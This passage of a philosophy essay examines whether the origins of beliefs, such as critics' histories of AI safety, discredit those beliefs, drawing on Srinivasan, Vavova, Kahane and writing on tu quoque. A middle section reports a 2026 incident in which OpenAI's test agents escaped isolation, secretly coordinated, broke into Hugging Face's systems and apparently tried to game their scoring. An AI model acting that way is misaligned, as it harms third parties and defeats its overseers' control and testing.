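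A debunker can also use the principle without believing it. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus compared his own arguments to a ladder that a man kicks away once he has climbed it. He aimed to show his opponents that their own premises left them knowing nothing. Rationalists, for example, teach people to distrust conclusions that suit their own group. Even a critic who doesn't accept this test might argue that the fear of AI fails it. The argument would then trouble only people who accept the test, and they could respond by relaxing the test instead of giving up the fear.

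### The search for neutral ground

Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, discusses attempts to discredit philosophers' judgements from outside philosophy, using psychology, sociology or history. She argues that a fact about where a judgement came from doesn't show that it is unjustified unless we add a premise about what knowledge or evidence requires, and that this premise is itself philosophical.

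Many of her examples involve a type of puzzle named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier. Suppose you read the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief is true and you have good reason for it, but most philosophers say you don't know the time. In 2003 researchers reported that people from different cultures answered such puzzles differently. A later, larger study suggests that people across cultures agree, but Srinivasan assumes for the sake of argument that culture determines people's answers, and asks what would follow.

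She tries five ways of completing the debunker's argument. Three use tests that came up earlier: whether people would still hold the belief if it were false, whether its truth helps to explain why they hold it, and whether they could easily have gone wrong. A fourth says it would be an incredible coincidence if a culture's judgements matched the truth. A fifth starts from the claim that a judgement is no more likely to be true than false, given only the evidence about its origin.

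That last argument ignores the rest of a person's evidence. In Srinivasan's example, Mary tells the truth half the time and says that Liz is in Hawaii. Mary's word alone makes it 50% likely that Liz is there, but it is much less likely if you have just seen Liz in Oxford. Similarly, a student may have first heard about AI risk from an unreliable campus group and later studied how AI systems behave. A determined debunker will say that the student has only the impression of having learned from those studies. But the debunker also has only the impression of having learned where the student's opinion came from, and needs to explain why that impression counts as evidence if the student's doesn't.

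Srinivasan thinks the argument from reliability is the most promising. Its first premise is that the origin of our judgements is strong evidence that our method could easily have led us to the opposite ones. Its second is that we should give up a judgement when we have such evidence and no counterevidence. Whether the evidence is strong depends on how we describe the method. If trained philosophers and everyone else use the same method, "thinking about the puzzle", it produces conflicting answers. If training gives philosophers a different method, other people's answers don't show that the philosophers' method is unreliable. The campus group raises the same difficulty, since "believing what your friends believe" is a poor method but "following the argument in a book that your friends lent you" may be a good one.

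Some philosophers also reject the other premise, because they think a person can keep a well-founded belief despite misleading evidence that it is unreliable. Srinivasan remarks that willingness to accept or deny the premise probably correlates with having studied philosophy at Oxford in the early twenty-first century. If so, people's views about the premise depend on where they studied, and by the argument's own standard they should stop relying on those views.

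This remark is half a joke, and she has no survey of opinion about that premise. She does cite a survey on a related question, in which 22.6% of undergraduates, but only 7.1% of philosophers with doctorates or faculty posts, accepted or leaned towards the view that we know nothing about the external world. Views about knowledge evidently vary with training, but this may be because the professionals have learned something. Her examples therefore show that debunkers risk defeating their own arguments, but they don't prove that every debunking argument defeats itself.

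Debunkers usually reply that their premises come from science. When the philosopher Robert Cummins was accused of using intuitions to argue against intuitions, he said his arguments rested on "psychology and successful scientific practice". Scientists care about reliability, but as Srinivasan says, no scientist has ever tested a claim as specific as the debunkers' premise about when to give up a judgement.

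She finds the same exchange in the philosophy of religion. Religious pluralists, who think that no single faith has the whole truth, point out that most Christians would have followed another religion if they had been born elsewhere. Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, answered that a pluralist born in medieval France probably wouldn't have been a pluralist. The pluralist John Hick replied that pluralism is a theory about religions, not another religion. That is true, but such theories also have historical origins, and Hick still had to explain why those origins matter less.

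Srinivasan argues that a debunking argument isn't answered by showing that it defeats itself, because many of us already accept its premises, and so our own views about knowledge undermine themselves. One remedy she considers, but doesn't endorse, is to accept that knowledge depends partly on luck. She imagines learning that Robert, a friend with generally good judgement, thinks homosexuality is immoral. Most people would conclude that something, perhaps a bigoted upbringing, had impaired Robert's judgement, and they would be right, though their only reason for thinking so is that homosexuality isn't immoral. On this view, people with a better upbringing were lucky, and they know something Robert doesn't. This is plausible, but it doesn't help settle a dispute, since Robert can say the same about them. AI safety researchers and AI ethicists could likewise each say that they were lucky in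 their teachers.

### Street and Chappell

The philosopher Sharon Street has used a debunking argument against moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Richard Chappell reconstructs her argument in a blog post, *Self-Undermining Skepticisms* (2015). People could hold many different moral outlooks without contradicting themselves, and moral facts don't cause anyone to hold the correct one. If those facts are independent of us, we have no independent grounds for expecting our moral beliefs to match them. The argument also relies on a principle Chappell calls genetic debunking, which says that we should give up a belief if its causes are insensitive to the truth and we have no independent grounds for thinking it reliable. It follows that either we have no moral knowledge or realism is false, and Street concludes that realism is false.

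Chappell, a realist, applies the principle to itself. People can deny it without contradicting themselves, and the truth about such an abstract matter doesn't cause anyone's beliefs about it. We also seem to have no independent grounds for thinking that our opinions about it are reliable, so by its own standard we should give it up.

Opinions about AI are better placed than the principle in this respect, because people can observe how existing AI systems behave and change their minds about them, but they can't observe a truth about the nature of justification.

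Street responds that the principle also depends on us. It is true for a person if the rest of that person's beliefs, worked out consistently, would lead them to it. Chappell objects that a consistent realist can reject the principle, so it would not be true for the people Street wants to convince. Srinivasan suggests reading Street's argument as a ladder, addressed to realists who already share Street's assumptions about knowledge. This reading makes the argument consistent, but it is then not addressed to Chappell, who doesn't share those assumptions.

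A commenter on Chappell's post raised a problem for giving up genetic debunking. The commenter had met a man who had seen the end of the world in a vision, and imagined him insisting that the meth he had taken was irrelevant. Chappell replied that visions are poor evidence for such a claim anyway, and that the meth was "neither here nor there". But meth use can't be irrelevant in general. If the man had reported a fire in the next street, it would matter a great deal whether he had taken meth. Some debunking principle must therefore be true, even if the one that Chappell attributes to Street is not.

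### Rini's regress

Regina Rini raises a different problem in "Debunking Debunking" (2016), which doesn't depend on applying a principle to itself. She argues that a debunker who says some moral judgements fail to track the truth has to rely on other moral judgements, just as you have to be able to tell a spider from a ball of dust to find out whether a cat can recognise spiders.

Yeo (2020), in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, works through an example. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The side track loops back, so if that one person weren't in the way, the trolley would come round and kill the five anyway. Matthew Liao and colleagues found that people's opinions about diverting it depended on whether they had just read about a different trolley case. A debunker can conclude that these opinions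 are unreliable. Rini's regress then goes as follows:

1. The debunker assumes that a process which is sensitive to the order of the cases doesn't track moral truth.
2. To support this, the debunker relies on moral judgements, for example that a false promise can't be wrong when you read about it first and permissible when you read about it second.
3. These judgements resemble the ones under attack, so they may be unreliable too.
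4. To check them, the debunker has to decide whether their causes track moral truth, and this requires more moral judgements, which also need checking.

If the checking never ends, Rini says, the debunker never reaches the conclusion.

Yeo replies that the debunker may not need judgements about particular acts. The concept of morality seems to imply that two situations can differ morally only if they also differ in some other way, and the order in which someone reads about them doesn't change the situations. Rini had argued that the concept doesn't rule out order mattering, since some pairs of "if" sentences seem true in one order and not in the other. The parallel is weak, because an earlier sentence can change what a later one means, but reading about one trolley case doesn't change the facts of another.

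Debunkers can sometimes make their case without relying on moral judgements. Elizabeth O'Neill, whose work Yeo describes, argues against trusting moral judgements that come from sympathy. She cites evidence that people attribute less pain to members of other groups and feel sympathy for robots. We can recognise these as mistakes about who is in pain without settling any moral question.

The case against AI safety also concerns a matter of fact, but Rini's problem can still arise. Suppose a critic says the campus group makes its members overestimate the danger of AI. The critic needs some idea of how large the danger is, and someone could in turn question the origins of an opinion that it is small. The critic can avoid this by testing the group on something both sides can check, such as its past forecasts.

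### Impartial benevolence and the badness of pain

Debunking can also spread to beliefs the debunker wants to keep. Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have argued that people object to pushing a man in front of a trolley, but not to diverting the trolley towards him, because our ancestors evolved a horror of hands-on violence. Singer, a utilitarian, thinks this discredits an intuition that many people use against utilitarianism. But as Kahane points out, the argument needs the premise that evolution doesn't track the truth about values, and if that premise is true, it discredits every value judgement we hold only because of evolution.

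In a 2012 article, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer tried to show that utilitarianism's central principle is exempt from debunking. They were responding to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought it was rational to pursue your own good and also rational to pursue everyone's, but could find no way to choose when the two conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that evolution explains why people favour themselves and their families, but not why they accept universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's. They thought we grasp this principle by reason. If so, debunking would weaken the case for self-interest but not the case for universal benevolence, and Sidgwick's conflict would be settled in favour of utilitarianism.

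Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, doubts some of this history but grants it for the sake of argument. Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good for anyone, so utilitarians also need beliefs about well-being, such as the belief that pain is bad. Evolution explains that belief better than it explains almost any other. Street had illustrated this with an imaginary creature that enjoyed breaking its own bones, which would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, we lose our justification for thinking that pain is bad, and universal benevolence has no practical implications.

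De Lazari-Radek and Singer accepted that evolution could plausibly explain beliefs about well-being. They thought that if it explained all of them, the only consequence would be that nobody could favor one theory of well-being on the ground that it alone escaped debunking. Kahane answers with the example of people who disagree about why their cult leader is great and then discover that they all believe in his greatness because they were brainwashed. They have lost their reason for thinking he is great at all, so they shouldn't go back to discussing which theory of his greatness is best.

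The dispute is therefore over whether a belief loses its justification when evolution explains it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think it does for the belief that we may favour ourselves and our families, but not for the belief that pain is bad. They could say that we also know pain is bad from experience, since anyone who burns a hand can feel it. But an egoist could reply that it feels just as obvious that your own pain matters more to you than a stranger's. A utilitarian who accepts the first claim and rejects the second needs to identify a difference between them that the evolutionary explanation doesn't provide.

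Kahane is right that the exemption fails as it stands. This doesn't refute utilitarianism, and he only advises utilitarians to stop using evolutionary arguments against their rivals. A debunker who exempts a belief also has to exempt whatever it depends on. A critic of AI safety may therefore have to exempt some moral beliefs, such as the belief that all people have equal worth, which anyone who condemns eugenics probably relies on.

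### The demand for pure origins

In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche traced Christian morality, and with it our belief in equality, to the resentment that slaves felt towards their masters. Queloz and Cueni (2019) argue in *Nietzsche as a Critic of Genealogical Debunking* that he was attacking the assumption that such a history would discredit a morality, whereas most readers think he meant to discredit Christian morality.

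Nietzsche expected historians to find "blood and horror" behind everything people value. Philosophy, for example, owed something to ancient slavery. If shameful origins discredited a value, no values would be left. Queloz and Cueni think he blamed this result on what they call the ascetic conception of values, the idea that anything of great value must have pure origins, free of self-interest, animal urges and struggles for power. On their reading, people who lose faith in their values when they learn where those values came from have set too high a standard for their origins.

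They illustrate this with three kinds of atheist. The first gives up God but keeps Christian morality as if nothing had changed, which Nietzsche accused George Eliot of doing. The second realises that these values were supposed to come from God and concludes that nothing has value. The third notices that this conclusion is still religious, since it assumes that only a higher source could make anything valuable. This atheist can look at the ugly history of values and still keep the ones that help people to live.

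On this view, someone who condemns eugenics doesn't have to give up equality even if Nietzsche was right about the slaves. But then transhumanism's eugenic past can't discredit transhumanism by itself either. In *Out of the Fly-Bottle*, Ratcliffe (2025) discusses a similar objection that Jürgen Habermas and Nancy Fraser made to Michel Foucault, the French historian of prisons and madness. They complained that Foucault criticised modern institutions by norms that his own method had called into question. Ratcliffe thinks they misunderstand Foucault, who wanted to show that our ways of thinking could have been different, not to prove that particular beliefs are unjustified. Gebru and Torres, however, do condemn what they describe, so they need norms that an embarrassing history wouldn't discredit.

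Nietzsche comes close to defeating his own argument when he presents the demand for purity as a leftover from religion. If origins don't discredit a value, a religious origin doesn't discredit this demand. Prescott-Couch (2023), in *Genealogy beyond Debunking*, makes a related point about accusing philosophers of religious assumptions. Those who believe in objective morality can always answer that the real religious assumption is that morality needs God. Nietzsche's case against the demand therefore has to rest on the claim that it would leave us with no values.

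That may be a good enough reason to change how we think about values, since we have to live by some, but it would be a bad reason to change a view about facts. Kahane observes that it isn't rational to reject an argument's premises just because its conclusion is disturbing. The standard debunking argument also doesn't depend on a belief having shameful origins. There is nothing shameful about tossing a coin, but it is still a bad way to decide whether AI is dangerous. Nietzsche's answer, as Queloz and Cueni read it, works against the complaint that AI safety has eugenicists among its ancestors. It doesn't help a student whose campus group would have taught the same thing whether or not AI was dangerous.

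## The view that only some origins discredit a belief

Selective debunking is the view that some origins discredit a belief while others don't, and that a test can tell them apart. If the student's campus group would have taught that AI is dangerous whatever the facts, that is a fault of that group, and another group might change its teaching when the evidence changed. A critic of AI safety who had such a test could use it without giving up every belief that has a social cause, but would have to accept its results for AI ethics too.

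The opposite view, that origins never matter, has an honourable history. As Srinivasan recounts in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued in 1938 that where a theory came from and whether it is well supported are separate questions. He had lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and was writing in Istanbul. He seems to have wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

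Reichenbach's distinction is a good answer to the Nazis, but some origins do matter. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, gives the example of learning that you believe Portland is the capital of Maine because someone hypnotised you. The hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital, but you should still doubt your belief.

### If the belief were false

The simplest test is whether the believer would hold the view even if it were false. A smoke alarm that sounds all day fails this test because it would sound whether or not there was a fire.

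We can look at how the campus group has responded to evidence on smaller questions, since we can't observe what it would teach if AI were harmless. Suppose its members predicted that a new AI system would deceive its testers, and it didn't. Their opinions respond to evidence if they became a little less worried, but probably don't if they said that the system must be hiding its intentions and would have been just as worried if it had deceived its testers. We could ask the same about a sociology department whose members said that AI would never do something and then saw it done.

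This test gives strange results as a definition of knowledge. In Srinivasan's example, people who think slavery is wrong would think so even if it weren't, so by this test they don't know that it is wrong. But they can know that Pharaoh wronged the Hebrews by enslaving them. If he hadn't wronged them in that way, it would be because he hadn't enslaved them, and then nobody would believe he had wronged them by doing so. It is odd to say that people can know Pharaoh's enslavement of the Hebrews was wrong but can't know that slavery is wrong. The test is more useful as a rough check on a source of opinions than as a rule about what anyone knows.

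### Good independent reason to expect error

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which hold because of what the words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

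Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, thought that someone in Cohen's position could count the upbringing as good luck. Vavova tests this answer with a thought experiment. You watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for chronically ill patients, and conclude that the therapy works. The experimenters then tell you that half the videos contained hidden cues that made people misread the data, and that they can't say which one you saw. You can't sensibly reply, "Pet therapy works, and I believe that it works, so I must have seen the harmless video." Anyone, including the experimenters, could have been misled by hidden cues at some time, but only you have evidence of a 50% chance that it happened to you.

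Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments that led them to it. She rejects a stricter rule, under which people would also have to revise a belief whenever they lacked an independent reason to think they were right. Nobody can give an independent reason for trusting all their beliefs at once, so the stricter rule would leave people with almost none.

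Under her rule, Cohen should worry if he regards Oxford and Harvard as equally good at training philosophers. One group of students must be wrong, and he has no independent reason to think it is Harvard's. But if he learned that Harvard's leading philosopher was very charismatic and Oxford's was dull, he could keep his opinion, because Harvard students would be more likely to have been swayed by their teacher's charisma.

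The same reasoning can discredit one side of the AI debate and spare the other. If the campus group drove out dissenters and the sociology department welcomed them, we would have a reason to distrust the group that didn't depend on any view about AI. If both drove out dissenters, both students should become less confident. General findings about bias are less useful for choosing between camps. McKenna, in *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief*, discusses psychological research suggesting that cultural background drives attitudes to politically contested science such as global warming. If this also happens with AI, all three camps have reason to be careful, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

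Vavova's rule also leaves open how much people should revise a belief, and even in which direction. Someone who learns that the campus group exaggerates should lower their estimate of the danger, but if they learn only that its members reason badly, they don't know whether to raise or lower it.

Some philosophers think two people can rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, for instance because one values simple theories and the other values theories that explain a lot. They might say neither student needs to worry. Vavova replies that people can still violate their own standards. A student who tries to be consistent may find that loyalty to friends has led them to excuse failed forecasts about AI that they would have held against anyone else.

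### Whether the origin adds anything to disagreement

"You just believe that because..." isn't always a criticism. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, imagines thinking a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory explains his belief and gives him a good reason for it.

White suspects that in cases like Cohen's, the history adds nothing to the more familiar worry that other intelligent and well-informed people disagree. He considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that if it had any, they would reject the distinction. Cohen should still be troubled. White's explanation is that Harvard's able professors would have persuaded their students, so the worry is again that able people disagree.

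If White is right, a history tracing AI safety from Galton to Silicon Valley gives a reader no more reason to doubt that AI is dangerous than being told that many well-informed people disagree. The same applies to a history of AI ethics and the claims made in that field.

Vavova replies that an origin can be troubling even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, their agreement should not reassure them. She also points out that different causes suggest different kinds of error. When two people disagree about a sum, one of them has probably made a slip, but bias or indoctrination is likely to have distorted many of a person's beliefs. This is convincing, though White's suspicion is right about many of the genealogies in the AI debate, which mainly remind readers that another camp exists. An origin adds something to the fact of disagreement when it shows which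 side is more likely to have made a mistake.

People often discredit a belief by its origins to avoid changing their own minds. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers*, calls this debunking reasoning and describes how, if we have reason to regard someone as biased, we can sometimes stop treating them as an equal whose dissent should lower our confidence. Each of the three camps has an obvious temptation to dismiss the other two this way, so we need a reason to suspect bias other than the person's disagreement with us.

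### Srinivasan's doubts

Srinivasan doubts that any such test can justify concluding from a belief's origin that it isn't knowledge. In the 2019 article, she considers the principle she regards as most promising for the critic, that a belief isn't knowledge if the way the person formed it could easily have led to a false one.

Besides the risk of self-defeat, the difficulty is again how to describe the believer's method. Srinivasan imagines a critic who says that her feminism is a product of leftist indoctrination. She would answer that her method is to reflect on the experiences of women, including her own, with the help of feminist theory. The critic will say that this answer assumes that feminism is true, but calling her method "believing what your teachers believed" assumes that her reflections didn't give her knowledge. In her view, nobody can settle how to describe the method without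 taking a side on feminism.

Anyone who keeps a belief despite a genealogical critique still has to think their own upbringing was the lucky one. Sometimes this is easy to accept. William Paley, who died before Darwin was born, thought living things showed signs of a designer. We were luckier, and we can be fairly confident that Paley would have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. But a Christian has much less reason to expect that more evidence would convert a Hindu.

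The AI debate includes disputes of both kinds. The dispute over whether people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves is closer to Paley's question, because experience with better systems could change minds on either side. The dispute over whether it would be good for digital minds to replace us is closer to the religious one. A genealogical critic who says the other camp was merely unlucky may be able to show this about control, but probably not about digital minds.

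Srinivasan also thinks that many critical genealogies are less about whether ideas are true than about what people do with them. Her example is the historian Samuel Moyn's argument that talk of human rights helped powerful states justify intervening abroad while global inequality grew. His argument could be correct even if everyone has those rights. Like Crary's criticism of longtermism, it is what Queloz calls ethical debunking, and it doesn't depend on any of these tests.

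Her objection about methods is strongest when the two sides share no evidence about who is reliable. In Vavova's experiment they do share some, because the experimenters' letter would worry a believer in pet therapy as much as a sceptic. Failed forecasts and suppressed objections can also be shared evidence, because people can recognise them without first deciding whether AI is dangerous.

### Whether outsiders can check the claim

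Another way around the objection is to see whether people whose views don't have the suspect origin can check the claim. Suppose AI safety researchers say that an AI system can break into a certain kind of network. A bank's security staff, who may never have heard of transhumanism, can build such a network and test the system on it. If the system gets in, nobody has to decide whether the researchers' method was "reasoning" or "believing one's friends".

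Nobody can check in advance the claim that AI will cause human extinction or the claim that it never will. This doesn't discredit either claim, but it means their origins remain relevant.

Outsiders who know enough to do the checking can also be hard to find. People usually learn about AI safety from people who work in it, and those who find it unconvincing tend to leave. The specialists who remain may agree because they know the subject best or because the doubters have left.

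### How much a biased source is worth

Some arithmetic shows what debunking does to a probability. Suppose you give a claim about AI risk a probability of 0.2 before an advocate comes along and asserts it. You think the advocate would assert it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 200 would be true and 800 false. The advocate would assert 180 of the true ones and 240 of the false ones, so 180 of the 420 assertions would be true. By Bayes' rule:

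0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

Now suppose you learn that the advocate would assert the claim with probability 0.9 whether it was true or false. The advocate would then assert 180 true claims and 720 false ones, so the probability that an asserted claim is true is 180/900, or 0.2. Debunking the advocate returns you to the probability you started with, not to zero, because an assertion that is equally likely either way isn't evidence against the claim. A critic who would deny the claim with probability 0.9 whether it was true or false also leaves you at 0.2.

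Most people fall somewhere between these cases. If you think the advocate is equally likely to be reliable, as in the first calculation, or completely biased, as in the second, the probability that the advocate would assert the claim if it were false is the average of 0.3 and 0.9, which is 0.6. Hearing the advocate assert it then raises your estimate from 0.2 to about 0.27. The table shows some combinations of an advocate who asserts the claim and a critic who denies it. In every row, the advocate asserts the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true, and the critic denies it with probability 0.9 if it is false.

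| Chance that the advocate asserts it if it is false | Chance that the critic denies it if it is true | Your estimate after hearing both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.11 |

If both sides are equally biased, their biases cancel out, but if one is more biased, you should move towards the view of the less biased side. "You too" is therefore an incomplete answer to a charge of bias, because it matters how biased each side is.

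These figures assume that the advocate's and critic's statements are independent of each other, given whether the claim is true, and that your starting figure of 0.2 doesn't already rely on either of them. Independence matters a great deal when people on one side repeat each other. Five independent advocates like the one in the first calculation would raise your estimate from 0.2 to 0.98. Five who all repeat what one of them concluded would raise it only to 0.43.

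The numbers used in this arithmetic need separate support. A critic who sets the advocate's second number at 0.9 because the advocate is a transhumanist is assuming the conclusion. The advocate's record on claims that can now be checked would be better evidence.

### When a company testifies against itself

A speaker's interest can also make testimony more convincing, when the testimony goes against it. Courts have long given extra weight to statements that damage the speaker, because people rarely invent them. Suppose a company would admit to a serious accident with probability 0.3 if it had happened and 0.003 if it hadn't. An admission would then raise your estimate that it happened from 0.2 to 0.96. The company's reluctance to admit real accidents hardly matters, because it is a hundred times less likely to admit to one that didn't happen.

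In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident", according to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, says OpenAI's own investigation later showed that the company hadn't known about the break-in until a week afterwards. OpenAI also conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

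OpenAI didn't come forward entirely of its own accord. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI took responsibility. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes outside pressure on the company to explain what had happened, and reports that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. The admission is therefore poor evidence of the company's candour, but it is nearly as strong as before as evidence of the break-in. A company that expects to be found out is more likely to admit a real accident, which raises the figure of 0.3, but it still has little reason to admit one that didn't happen.

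The possibility that OpenAI wanted publicity is a bigger problem. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*) that the announcement was obviously "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". This is close to Gebru's view that frightening warnings can advertise a product. If a company gains by seeming to have dangerously clever AI, it has some reason to exaggerate, and the figure of 0.003 should be higher. If it were 0.03, the admission would raise your estimate only to 0.71.

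Hutchins's suspicion applies to some of OpenAI's statements more than others. A story about agents clever enough to break into another company might impress customers. An admission that nobody at OpenAI noticed for a week is much less likely to impress them, so it deserves more trust. OpenAI's assurance that it has since improved its monitoring serves its interests, and the admissions around it don't make it more reliable. Forlini notes that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it had given the agents.

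### METR's investigation

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its own account in August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of what agents had done and how they had reasoned. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had worked out a way to communicate, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Agents joined in despite recognising that it went beyond their assigned tasks. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test, so that they could trick the scoring system.

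A genealogical critic could cite several facts about the investigation's origins. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, used to work for Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist grant-maker that Dustin Moskovitz funds. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the text. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where it notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that wanting good working relationships with AI companies, and not wanting to discourage them from inviting investigators in, influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit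 for an independent investigation.

People who have long warned about AI might want the incident to look alarming, while people who need access to AI companies might want to play it down. These interests don't necessarily cancel out, but a critic can't predict from Cotra's old job alone which way the account is biased.

A greater problem is that METR relied on records OpenAI supplied. If OpenAI had left out something important, METR would probably have missed it too, so the two accounts aren't independent in the sense the arithmetic requires. METR also says it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so its count of the agents involved deserves less confidence than its claim that the attack happened. There is better evidence for the attack itself, because Hugging Face published its own technical account in July, with material from its own systems.

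So the company that suffered the attack, the company whose agents carried it out, and outside investigators all agree that it happened. A reader can accept this while believing everything Gebru and Torres say about the origins of AI safety. The incident supports the limited conclusions that AI agents can cause harm nobody asked for, that large numbers of them can cooperate in doing it, and that a leading company can fail to notice for days. AI ethicists can use these conclusions to argue for holding companies responsible, and AI safety researchers can use them to argue that AI is difficult to control.

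### What the incident leaves open about extinction

The agents were aiming for a good score on a test, and nobody found that they were trying to seize power. According to Forlini, OpenAI was running them without the safeguards it uses for its public products, and had given them a lot of computation to use on problems that may have been impossible. An optimist can reasonably say that better precautions would have prevented the attack. A pessimist can reply that more capable agents will be harder to contain, and that companies will sometimes be careless again.

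Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said that it might be the last one. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose writer disclosed having a fiancé at the rival company Anthropic, complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the incident's implications. These are judgements about what the incident means for the future, and agreement about what happened in July doesn't settle them.

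Suppose two people each give a later catastrophe a probability of 0.2. One thinks that an incident like this had a 0.9 chance of happening by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 0.6 chance if it isn't. That person should raise the probability to about 0.27. The other thinks that careless testing made such an incident just as likely either way, and should stay at 0.2. Changing the second person's mind would take evidence that carelessness isn't the only cause, such as agents repeatedly escaping from companies that had taken every precaution they knew.

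## When "you too" is a fallacy and when it is a good reply

A doctor who smokes tells a patient to give up cigarettes, and the patient answers, "You smoke too." But cigarettes cause cancer whether or not the doctor smokes. Logicians call this kind of answer a tu quoque, Latin for "you too", and most textbooks treat it as a fallacy. The usual reason, given on the reference website The Fallacy Files, is that an accuser's own guilt has no bearing on whether the accusation is true. The site's example is a 1997 interview in which Osama bin Laden answered American accusations of terrorism by accusing the United States of the same thing, and concluded that there was "no base for what the US says".

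The philosopher Trudy Govier doubted that people often reason so badly. Govier (1981), in *Worries About Tu Quoque as a Fallacy*, agreed that it would be a blatant mistake to call a principle false because someone who recommends it doesn't follow it. But she thought that most people who complain about hypocrisy have something more like this in mind:

1. A recommends a principle.
2. A doesn't follow it.
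3. So A doesn't take it seriously.
4. So other people needn't take A's recommendation seriously.
5. So whatever reason people have for following the principle, it doesn't come from A.

In 1978 outdoor workers in Calgary went on strike for seven weeks and settled for a raise of about 8%, after the city's aldermen told them that wages had to stay low to control inflation. A year later the aldermen voted themselves a 48% raise. Inflation may still have been a danger, but the workers could no longer take the aldermen's word for it. Govier admitted that none of the steps is certain and that the one from line 3 to line 4 depends on assumptions about trust. Her conclusion also removes only one reason for a principle and leaves any others in place.

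### What hypocrisy is evidence of

Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, worked out in more detail what we can learn from a person who doesn't practise what they preach. The person may be insincere. If a father smokes but tells his son not to, the son may suspect that his father doesn't believe the warning, and it makes little sense to accept a claim on the authority of someone who doesn't believe it.

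Charges of hypocrisy are often mistaken. A child with a 7:30 bedtime may protest that Daddy stays up later, but adults need less sleep. A vegetarian who once gives in to a plate of ribs is weak-willed but may still be sincere. An atheist who was an altar boy thirty years ago has changed his mind. Aikin therefore counts people as hypocrites only if they regularly break their own rule, in similar circumstances, at around the time they recommend it.

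Bad conduct can also cast doubt on someone's competence. Aikin wouldn't take advice about marriage from a man who beats his wife, even if the man had never spoken about violence. But the failing has to be closely related to the subject. When William Bennett, an American politician who wrote about virtue, turned out to be a heavy gambler, some people said he had lost the authority to criticise anybody. Aikin thinks that goes too far, because gambling has little to do with honesty or courage.

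One might object that none of this matters if the speaker gives an argument we can examine. Aikin answers that an insincere or incompetent speaker may have picked the evidence selectively, and people who don't know the subject can't tell. This is a fair answer, but only for those people. A patient who can read the research on lung cancer doesn't need to know whether the doctor smokes. The conduct of AI researchers, like their origins, matters most to readers who have to take their word.

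Hypocrisy can also suggest that a proposal is unworkable. The conservative writer Peter Schweizer asked how liberals' prescriptions could work for everyone else if they didn't work for liberals. If people believe in a plan, have the means to follow it, and still don't, the plan may be too demanding. Aikin accepts this but describes a counter he calls tu quoque judo. Al Gore, who campaigns against global warming, travels by aeroplane. If even Gore can't manage without flying, this supports his complaint that governments and industry have done too little to provide alternatives. Aikin compares him to a passenger in a train robbery who says everyone should rush the robber. The passenger isn't a hypocrite for staying seated until the others move, because anyone who goes alone will get shot.

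In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months, and in the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI. xAI went on to train ever larger models, so this was more than a single lapse, and a reader can reasonably give his signature less weight. An opponent of the letter might add that a voluntary pause can't work if even the people who ask for one won't wait. Its supporters can reply that Musk proved their point, since the letter complained of an "out-of-control race" and asked governments to step in if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. None of this shows whether the systems are dangerous.

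### Holding people to what they said before

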